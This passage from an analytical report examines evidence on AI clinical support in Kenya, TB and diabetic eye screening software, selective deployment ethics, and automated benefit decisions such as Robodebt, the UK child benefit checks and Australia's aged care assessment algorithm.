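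Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool, with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and 52 officers had the AI tool while 51 did not. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group they were in. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care or turned out to have had a missed diagnosis.

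Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), a difference that was not significant. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because each clinic's patients were split unevenly between the groups. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where officers with AI saw most of the patients, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool.

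Six Kenyan family physicians rated officers' written records of 2,000 visits. When officers had AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

### Why better decisions may not show up in patients' health

Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, some of which clear up by themselves, and that many patients need little treatment. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change few outcomes. Korom and colleagues' figures suggest that the tool prevents about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent one or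 two of the roughly 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

A trial needs many patients to detect so small a change. Agweyu and colleagues designed theirs to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The sample-size formula used earlier for screening tools gives a total of about 7,000 patients, including the trial's 50% allowance for similarities among patients of the same officer. Detecting a fall to 1.5%, roughly the trial's best estimate of the benefit, would take about 32,000 patients, and a fall to 1.75% about 138,000. Hospital admissions and deaths matter more but are rarer, with 33 among all the patients enrolled. The sponsor hired two academics to study an extension of the trial. They calculated that detecting modest changes in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend it.

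Other explanations are possible. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the group without AI had probably used the tool that spring and kept good habits from it. During that rollout, the share of visits in which officers with AI triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than at a poorly run clinic. And 14 days is too short to show the benefit of finding high blood pressure, for example, although the trial found no significant increase in such diagnoses either.

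NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a benefit that the trial's main measure could easily miss. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow signal prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says that without the signal she would have sent him home. His cold might then have cleared up, and he might have seemed well in a phone call two weeks later.

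The tool's language model cost four cents per patient to run, not counting development, coaching or the record system that the tool depends on. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

### What the trial says about AI acting alone

Clinical officers made every decision in both Penda studies, so the results provide evidence about decision support but little about autonomous use. In the study by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An officer could stop that 4% from reaching a patient. But in these visits, officers fully followed the advice only about a fifth of the time, and the experts judged the officer's choice to follow or ignore it unjustified 72% of the time. An autonomous version would have delivered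 more of both the good and the bad advice, and the trial cannot show which would have mattered more.

An autonomous system would also have to gather the facts itself. AI Consult could warn Njeri about a fast heartbeat only because someone had measured it, and she had to use her stethoscope to find the murmur.

Penda therefore only partly fits the claimed pattern. Its patients live where doctors are scarce, and language models are trained mostly on text from rich countries, but the tool has little autonomy. Formal oversight was light in one respect, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided the product fell outside its scope. But the trial had its own ethics review and safety board, which a clinic that bought a similar tool might not have.

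### Software that reads tuberculosis X-rays

Health programmes already let software screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) on its own. The software scores each image, often from 0 to 100, for how likely it is to show TB, and people who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software for screening people aged 15 and over, advising that it "may be used in place of human readers". The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) kept the same advice.

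The software's autonomy is limited because it decides who gets a sputum test, not who gets treatment. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a copy of WHO's announcement, says that people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. A false positive therefore usually leads to one extra test, but a false negative may never be discovered.

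WHO's experts found that the accuracy of three software products for detecting TB on X-rays overlapped with that of human readers. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the comparison may have understated the software's advantage, because the people who read X-rays in many clinics have no training in radiology. The experts also noted that the software could not detect other lung diseases. A radiologist looking for TB might notice a tumour that the software would miss.

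Each programme has to set its own threshold. Scores vary with the X-ray machine, the software version and the other illnesses common in the area, and the best trade-off depends on how common TB is. Suppose a threshold finds 90% of TB cases and correctly clears 70% of people without TB. In a community where 4% of people have TB, a programme would do nine sputum tests for each case it found. Among patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, of whom perhaps 15% have TB, it would do about three.

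The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) used computer-aided detection software to screen for tuberculosis in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where about a third of people live in extreme poverty. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adjusted the threshold score for referral. They started at 25 so that the software would refer 35% of people, the same share as the radiologists had. Two weeks later it was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. After eight months they raised it to 32. They screened 14,739 people in about a year and found 633 cases.

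After the last change, which raised the threshold, referrals fell from 32.6% of people screened to under 25%, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. That is at least 76 fewer referrals and seven fewer confirmed cases per 1,000 people screened. The drop in cases may partly reflect who came for screening, but the higher threshold may also have missed people whom the lower one would have caught.

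The team could not count the cases it missed, because it took sputum only from people who had symptoms or a score above the threshold. Symptoms were a weak safeguard, since more than 60% of the confirmed cases in MSF's Manila project had none (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025, *Scanned*). Testing a small random sample of people with low scores would give an estimate of the missed cases, much as Britain's welfare department does with low-risk requests.

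TB screening comes closer to the claimed pattern than Penda does. The software replaces a human reader in poor places, and someone it wrongly clears has little chance of finding out. But its data are thinner for some groups than for others, and showing that poor people got the software first would require a comparison with richer places.

### Eye tests without an eye doctor

Software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes goes further by giving the patient a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test already in use in American clinics, was accurate in its main trial, but a diagnosis can help save a patient's sight only if the patient then sees a specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested whether the software led to that follow-up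 at an American diabetes centre for young people.

Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) report in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* that 16 of the 25 patients (64%) whom the software referred went to their appointment. In the comparison group, staff advised all 83 patients to have a routine eye examination, and 18 (22%) did. The two groups had received different messages, and a patient who has just heard that the software found damage has more reason to go than one due for a check-up.

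A trial in Rwanda tested whether patients were more likely to act on a referral if they got it immediately. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of research on diabetic eye disease, software assessed all 827 patients and referred 275. Half of those referred, chosen at random, got the result at once. The others waited three to five days while a person graded their photographs. Immediate results increased hospital attendance, but only to about 52%, compared with 40% among those who waited.

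Leigh and colleagues combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend their referral when AI was part of the screening, but they rated the certainty of this evidence as low. The studies differed greatly, only two were randomised, and some clinics that used AI also began sending reminders or phoning patients to arrange appointments. A remote human grader who answered within minutes might achieve a similar result. The studies measured attendance, so they don't show how many people kept their sight.

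The software sometimes cannot grade photographs taken in ordinary clinics. It could not grade 58% of the images in a Thai field study included in the review by Leigh and colleagues, compared with none in the American trial of young people. For the first few months the Thai clinics did not use drops to widen patients' pupils, and without them a clear photograph is harder to get. Attendance there was 89% with AI grading the images and either 71% or 77% with nurses grading them, as the review gives both figures. A tool that rejects more than half of its images will create a lot of work for the specialists it was meant to spare.

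*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a planned trial that would measure benefit more strictly. It would randomise 2,364 people and count how many of those who really have serious eye damage reach the clinic. Referrals of healthy people to a specialist would not count as a benefit.

All these systems only detect disease. None of them adjusts a patient's treatment, as the heart-failure agents planned in the United States would.

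### Is imperfect AI better than nothing?

People who want to use AI where clinicians are scarce often argue that an imperfect tool is better than nothing. This argument holds only if patients would otherwise get no care, the tool is accurate enough for them, and buying it takes nothing away from hiring and training staff.

Without AI, most patients in these studies would still have had some care. At Penda, they would have seen the same officer. Radiologists were already reading X-rays at MSF's screening site in Manila, and Rwandan patients would have had their results a few days later. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries are among people who had already reached the health system, so poor care is at least as big a problem as absent care. The assumption that patients would otherwise have had no care is most plausible for screening,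 because most people with TB in Tondo had no symptoms and no reason to seek care.

How accurate a tool must be depends on what it replaces. Suppose that 40 people in a town of 1,000 have TB, 16 of them have symptoms, and half of those 16 would eventually go to a clinic. Without screening, the clinic finds eight cases. Software that detects 90% of cases would find 36, and a poor product that detects half would find 20. The poor product could still harm someone with a cough who stays at home because it cleared him, so the team in Tondo tested everyone with symptoms, whatever their score. In a town with a good radiologist, the poor product would be worse than what it replaced.

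A tool can also fail for some groups even when its average result is good, as with the chest X-ray models that more often cleared sick patients on public insurance. Min and colleagues report that TB software is less accurate for people who have HIV or have had TB before, and that programmes often keep the manufacturer's threshold without knowing they can change it. Penda could adapt its tool because it had its own technical and clinical staff, who rewrote the instructions so that the software would not ask for tests the clinics could not do. Few small clinics have such a team, so a good result at Penda is weaker evidence that a tool will work for them.

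These studies offer the least evidence on whether AI displaces spending on staff, because none of them followed budgets or hiring. At Penda the software seems to have depended partly on coaching by managers, since diagnostic and treatment errors did not clearly fall until the coaching began. But other uses would need fewer people. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who did not take part in the trial, told NPR that AI might draft notes so that health workers could see more patients, or talk to patients itself. A health ministry short of money could treat AI that talks to patients as a reason not to train more clinical officers.

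Spending on machines can also leave too little for the care that should follow. A portable X-ray machine with software and an extended warranty can cost up to $100,000, according to Min and colleagues, who say they have seen systems stand unused because nobody provided instructions or support. They urge donors to also pay for training, laboratory tests and treatment. In the example above, the 36 positive results would not help anyone if the clinic had run out of TB drugs.

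Using AI tools may also change clinicians' skills. The fall in red warnings at Penda suggests that officers learned from the tool, although they may only have learned what to write to avoid the warnings. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could instead erode clinicians' skills. An officer who could no longer manage without the software would be worse off than before whenever the internet failed. A better test would compare districts that adopt such tools with similar ones that do not, counting their clinicians and checking their unaided skills after several years.

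### Withholding a tool from people it serves badly

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, describe three choices for developers whose tool is good enough for most patients but not for a group with thin data. They can delay the tool until it works for everyone, release it to everyone, or release it only to the groups for whom it works well. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the last option, selective deployment, in some cases. Selective deployment would reverse the claimed pattern, because the people with the thinnest data would get automation last.

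Researchers at Cambridge used data on almost a million women to build a tool that predicts how women with breast cancer will respond to treatments. They left men out because only one man has breast cancer for every 100 women, and the disease differs between the sexes. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right, because women gained while men lost nothing they already had and avoided predictions that might have harmed them. Withholding the tool would have made women worse off without helping any man.

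Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients as in dark-skinned ones, so pictures of it on dark skin are scarce. Google released its DermAssist app in Europe in 2021 for people of all skin tones. The app drew on a model trained on 16,530 images covering 26 conditions, and 46 of those images showed the darkest skin type. Nobody has published enough about the app's performance to show whether it harmed dark-skinned users. Ethicists therefore ask, hypothetically, whether Google should offer the app only to light-skinned people if it helped them and harmed dark-skinned people.

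The main objection is based on historic injustice. Dark-skinned patients, unlike men as a group, have suffered medical neglect, which is partly why the images are missing. They have had less access to care and have reason to distrust medical research after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Withholding the tool would make them wait again because of an earlier wrong, while a group that is already better off benefits further. Nobody would accept a shortage of data as an excuse for a hospital to refuse emergency care to dark-skinned people.

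Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a hospital can open its emergency room to everyone by changing a policy, but a policy change cannot make a tool accurate when the data it needs do not exist. They argue that releasing the tool to everyone would harm the people the objection is meant to protect, while delaying it would let light-skinned patients die without saving anyone else. They accept that worse-off people deserve extra weight, but not so much that a small gain for them, or none, outweighs any loss to others. To repair the injustice, they propose urgent data collection, easier and subsidised access to specialists, and an open explanation of why the tool excludes some people.

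The reply is convincing only if the excluded group can get assessed another way. A dark-skinned patient in London who cannot use the app can see a dermatologist, even if the wait is long. In a district without a dermatologist, that patient would get no assessment, and a weak tool might do more good than harm. Vandersluis and Savulescu would themselves release the app to everyone, and tell each group how accurate it was for them, if it found some cancers and its errors mostly sent healthy people to a doctor unnecessarily.

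Developers should also check whether the tool fails the group. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, removing every image of very dark skin from the training data barely widened the accuracy gap. A small number of training images is therefore a reason to test a tool on a group, but it doesn't prove the tool will harm them. Google's validation data had one image of the darkest skin type out of 4,146, too few to show whether the tool fails on that skin type.

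Exclusion also requires knowing who belongs to the group. WHO's advice on TB software amounts to selective deployment because it does not cover children under 15, and a screening team can easily ask someone's age. But the team may not know who has HIV, so it cannot reliably exclude those for whom the software is less accurate. Software that detects unfamiliar cases could in theory identify whom to exclude, but Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that such methods are often unreliable. Where exclusion would not work, they favour delaying the tool for everyone until it performs reasonably well for the group at risk.

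They also concede that their proposal could weaken the incentive to serve small groups, because a company could sell a cheaper version for the majority and vaguely promise to serve everyone else later. They want regulators to require a sound scientific reason for each exclusion and a timely plan to end it, with public money where a small group would never be profitable. Exclusions can last for years even without a commercial motive. In June 2025, four years after first recommending TB software for adults, WHO still did not recommend it for children.

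## Official inquiries into automatically stopped benefits

Investigators with access to internal papers have examined Australia's Robodebt and the British child benefit checks that stopped the Belfast mother's payments. Both schemes wrongly stopped or reclaimed benefits, and both matched data using fixed rules, unlike the learned fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

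Australia's Department of Human Services had for years used tax records to look for people who had understated their earnings while on benefits. When there was a large mismatch, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. Under Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the department treated the tax figure as correct unless the claimant disproved it, according to the official inquiry's final report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

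An Australian claimant's benefit depends on what she earns in each fortnight, but the tax figure was a total that her employer reported for a period that could be as long as the whole tax year. Officials estimated her fortnightly earnings by dividing the total equally among the fortnights in the period, a method known as averaging.

In an invented example, a student claims benefits for half the year while she has no job, then earns A$1,300 a fortnight for the other half. Her employer reports A$16,900 for the year, which averages A$650 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. If claimants lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$150 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The department would demand A$3,250 and could add a 10% penalty, although she owed nothing. Averaging would give the right answer for a claimant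 who earned A$650 every fortnight.

The data were therefore thin for people with irregular work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, singles out students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. The department could have filled the gap properly by using its legal powers to ask employers for more information, as its officers had routinely done before.

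### Leaving claimants to disprove the debt

Robodebt "effectively reversed the onus of proof", according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department also made the proof hard to supply by asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, even though its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some claimants did not want a former boss to learn they had been on benefits.

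Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to force people to reply online. The inquiry found that they did this to save staff time, which the department needed to do to reach its savings target. In the cost model described earlier, an organisation that counts only contested errors gains from this omission.

Many people probably never saw the letters, because the department wrote to former claimants at old postal addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. If someone did not reply, the department averaged their income and raised a debt. It could also do this when people replied. The letter asked them to confirm their employer and total earnings, and some did so because the total was right, without being warned that the department would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department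 had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The false debts began before the scheme was automated. In 2015 staff ran a manual version that also relied on the tax figure when people did not reply. Automation made the error far more common. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its officers had once reviewed in a year.

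### Why the scheme lasted four years

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

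By January 2017 the press was reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, was examining the scheme. Social services officials gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. His April report concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it to rebut critics.

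On appeal, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside a number of debts because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department reassessed those claimants but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants could not easily learn that the argument had worked. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials neither obtained a final version nor acted on the draft.

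Two claimants ended the scheme by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first claimant's debt as zero, hoping the case would end without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case and announced in November that it would stop raising debts solely from averages.

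### What Robodebt cost

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had asserted them against about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Although the debts had no legal basis, some of these people had been overpaid. When the department recalculated their debts from better information, the new figure was sometimes at least as large as the sum it had taken.

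The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek review, a plain explanation of the process, and rules that independent experts could inspect. It also recommended a system for publishing first-level appeal decisions that involve significant points of law.

The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose investigators concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. No test of the scheme's accuracy would have uncovered this deception. The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and referred nobody for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence.

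Claimants had already won A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, on top of refunds. Documents that the royal commission made public then gave them grounds to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. People from whom the government recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, and those with larger claims can submit evidence. For the first time, the settlement also covers people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death.

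About 125,000 people have registered for the robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), fewer than a third of those the scheme affected. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the agency invited people to register by post, email, text message or online inbox, and that only those who registered by mid-May 2026 can receive a payment. Some people may have decided that the money was not worth the trouble, but former claimants who missed the debt letters could have missed this invitation for the same reason.

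Robodebt meets three parts of the test. Its data were thinnest for people with irregular earnings, the department raised debts automatically when people did not reply, and claimants had great difficulty contesting them. The inquiries did not examine whether officials had used similar methods on better-off people, so the evidence on early deployment is incomplete. The royal commission did find one sign of harsher treatment. The government had abolished a six-year limit on recovering social security debts, and the commission saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

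### A safeguard lost between pilot and rollout

The National Audit Office traced many of the problems with Britain's child benefit checks to changes HMRC made after its 2024 pilot. In the pilot, experienced staff checked HMRC's payroll records for each parent the Home Office had matched. They dropped 12% of the matches because they found evidence that the parent still worked in the UK, and those families kept their payments and never received a letter.

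HMRC planned to use similarly experienced staff when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and considered the payroll check too complicated for them. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff decided this at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risk. HMRC had not put a senior official in charge of the scheme, so nobody had clear responsibility for approving such a change.

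In a second, accidental change, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer search gives more chances for a false match, such as flagging a parent for a long absence that ended before the child was born.

HMRC also sent everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It wanted to identify people with a continuing right to British benefits under the Brexit agreement, but British families who had been on holiday got the same letter. Nobody had tested the letter. Parents who had travelled elsewhere got a six-page version. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people received the longer one, but believed most did.

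By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. In its busiest week it opened more than 5,000, compared with 3,656 in the whole ten-month pilot. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so a six-week suspension would withhold about £270.

The auditors recalculated the results of both stages as shares of all the matches HMRC had investigated, including those it removed through payroll checks.

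| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot (4,183 matches) | First rollout (23,794 matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Not eligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Removed by a payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Not yet decided | 0% | 3% |

In the rollout, 59% of the families were either eligible or removed by payroll checks, compared with 46% in the pilot. Checking payroll first would have spared about 5,300 families a suspension but would not have helped the other 8,800 eligible families. Among families not removed by the check, 48% were eligible in the rollout and 39% in the pilot, so the missing check does not explain the whole difference.

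HMRC's explanation is that it later let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably made the check easier to pass, so the 38% may miss some people who had emigrated. The pilot figure may instead be too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up on it.

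### Why the published figures differ

News reports have given several totals for the same rollout. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that 13,700 families had their benefits wrongly suspended and 9,600 were ineligible, citing a letter HMRC sent to MPs in March 2026. The auditors' figures for April are 14,156 and 9,010. The figures differ partly because the auditors counted 507 cases as undecided, as HMRC had first judged them ineligible and then reopened them after a challenge.

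The National Audit Office's press summary refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants. That number seems to leave out the 5,327 families whom HMRC cleared through payroll records, although they had lost their payments too. HMRC told MPs in January that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong, then cut its estimate to about 60% in March.

Not every suspension was a mistake. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) refers to 23,000 families who wrongly lost their benefits, but that is roughly the total number of suspensions, including 9,010 of people who were not eligible. The pilot also has two success rates. HMRC's 61% is a share of the enquiries it opened, while the auditors' 54% is a share of those enquiries plus the matches that staff removed beforehand.

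### How HMRC put the scheme right

HMRC responded much faster than the Australian department. Problems became apparent in mid-October 2025, when more parents called and MPs and journalists took up their cases. Within two to four weeks HMRC had changed the process. It trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check, allowed parents to confirm their eligibility by phone, gave them four more weeks to reply, and apologised. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

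HMRC took two to four weeks to change its procedures, but some families waited much longer for their money. Of the enquiries that ended in a family's favour, HMRC had completed 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not tell the auditors how long families went without payment on average.

HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, about £63 each. That is roughly one payment for every 280 families whose benefit had been wrongly stopped for a time. HMRC pointed to the low total as a sign of how claimants had fared, but a parent who had just answered 70 questions to get her benefit back might not have wanted to make another claim.

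HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross. It had assumed savings of £128 million for the first year, but it opened fewer enquiries than planned and found fewer ineligible claims. It has not yet calculated the full cost of running the scheme and correcting the mistakes. The auditors described the use of travel data as an innovative way to deal with a real source of fraud and error, and recommended that HMRC control the risks better.

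HMRC began a second rollout in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new cases a week, which it doubled in the second half of April. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and it asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. The payroll check comes first again, and the travel data include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. A separate team initially checked how every case was handled.

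According to The Detail, the payroll check does not cover parents who are self-employed or living on benefits, and they make up most of the cases. HMRC can therefore clear an employee without contacting her, while a parent with no job has to answer a letter. The new safeguard is weakest for the families HMRC has the least data on, and those without work are also likely to have little money.

### Does the child benefit case fit the pattern?

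The data were thinner for Northern Ireland, where, by The Detail's count, about 90% of the suspensions were wrong, compared with 59% across the UK. HMRC now excludes Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland from the checks. In April it readmitted those travelling elsewhere, because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to that in the rest of the UK. As the auditors describe the exclusion, a mother who flew to Italy and returned through Dublin could still be flagged. She would have a month to reply before losing any money.

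The Northern Irish families were harder to track because of where they lived, whatever their income. The case is not evidence that automated systems are used on poor people first, because well-off families also get child benefit and the scheme did not reach the Northern Irish families before others.

It is harder to judge how autonomous the scheme was. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that staff decided whether to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. But it had removed only about 5% of the Home Office's matches before suspending payments, for reasons such as an existing enquiry or a parent's government posting abroad. The scheme was therefore close to autonomous when suspending payments, while staff used much more judgement in the final decision. Figures on how long staff spent on each suspension, and how often they declined to suspend,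 would allow a firmer conclusion.

Contesting a suspension was difficult at first but became easier after the publicity. Claimants could usually show that they were still in the country, and many could rely on payroll records that HMRC already held, whereas Robodebt claimants had to reconstruct their fortnightly earnings from years before. This difference may partly explain why the confusion lasted weeks in Britain but years in Australia, as may the fact that HMRC's managers acknowledged the problem instead of hiding it.

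### Failures that no inquiry examines

Neither case shows how common such failures are, because both inquiries followed public complaints. A similar scheme that wrongly stops benefits for 500 people who don't complain, or who complain separately, might never lead to an inquiry.

HMRC's figures for its other work give an idea of what could be missing. It told the auditors that about 50% of its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error, as did about 40% of its earlier enquiries into tax credits, a now-closed benefit for low-income workers and families. Many people who had done nothing wrong therefore had to answer questions in those schemes too. The figures do not show how many of them lost money in the meantime, and the enquiries may not all have caused the same harm.

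The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and wrongly accepted that it was lawful, despite having access to officials and documents. The royal commission got further because it could hold public hearings and obtain papers that officials had withheld. It recommended a legal duty on agencies to help the Ombudsman, and asked the government to consider a permanent body to monitor and audit automated decisions. If such a body picked schemes at random, including ones that nobody had complained about, it could begin to estimate how often they fail.

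## Appeals, overrides and complaints

Official inquiries are rare, so most people who think an automated decision is wrong have to use an ordinary channel, such as a request for review, an appeal to a tribunal or a complaint to a regulator. Agencies count these cases, but the counts are a poor guide to how many decisions are wrong.

### What appeal figures can measure

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 1,000 applicants in each of two districts.

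| | Poorer district | Richer district |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 20 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 8 | 8 |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 18 |
| Appeal rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Success rate | 64% | 64% |

The agency's appeal records for the two districts are identical, although a refusal is ten times as likely to be wrong in the poorer one. The low appeal rate there does not reflect the 180 people who had good grounds to appeal but did not.

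The high success rate is also a poor guide to the number of wrong refusals, because it covers only people who appealed, most of whom had good reason to. Applying it to everyone refused would suggest 640 wrong refusals in each district, more than three times the true number in one and 32 times the true number in the other. We can conclude from these figures only that each district made at least 18 wrong refusals. Even that assumes reviewers never overturn a correct decision, but some appeals succeed because the claimant produces a document the agency had never seen.

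To find the real error rate, the agency would have to recheck refusals that nobody appealed. Among 100 such cases picked at random, it would expect to find about 19 mistakes in the poorer district and none in the richer one.

Real differences in who appeals are smaller than this, but they run in the same direction. In the American research on insurance claims described earlier, poorer patients challenged refusals less often and won less often when they did. They may have had weaker cases, or they may have had equally good cases and less help presenting them. If the second explanation is right, their success rate understates the errors too.

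Illness, disability and language barriers also make it harder to appeal. An agency's records do not show whether a person who did not appeal accepted the refusal, could not read the letter, or was too ill to answer it in time.

### Home care in Australia

Since November 2025, a fixed formula has decided how much government-funded help older Australians get at home. An assessor visits or phones, asks a long list of questions and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as rules-based, so the tool resembles Robodebt more than the machine-learning fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

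The assessor is not allowed to change the result. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, describes a Senate hearing at which an independent senator asked officials what the assessor was for. Julia Atkinson of the health department answered that the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. By that account, a human makes every decision, but that decision does not cover the funding.

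Assessors can also write notes in their own words, which help them draw up a support plan afterwards, but the algorithm does not use these notes. A fact that fits none of the set questions therefore cannot affect the funding, even if the assessor has recorded it. About 24% of assessments take place by phone, where the assessor cannot see how the person moves around the house.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* describes another problem with the tool, which combines 11 tests whose separate errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. Many of those errors would be too small to change anyone's funding level, though. No study has measured how well the combined result predicts the care people turn out to need.

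In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the organiser describes a partner with a brain tumour who needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level three of four under the old scheme, and the algorithm assigned level three of eight at reassessment. The couple cannot cover the difference from a pension of A$900 a fortnight. One account cannot show how common such results are.

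#### How the override disappeared

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early departmental guidance promised assessors the power to override the tool. Officials told senators that the government decided to remove that power while preparing the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the launch, but would say only that the decision was "made by government". Providers and consumer advocates had no say in it. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

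The override was available when the tool was first tested in 2022, in a small trial with actors playing the older people. The department also points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023. But those trials covered the questions rather than the formula, which nobody can correct, and it emerged in Senate hearings that the department had not trialled the algorithm before the rollout.

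#### The case for a fixed rule

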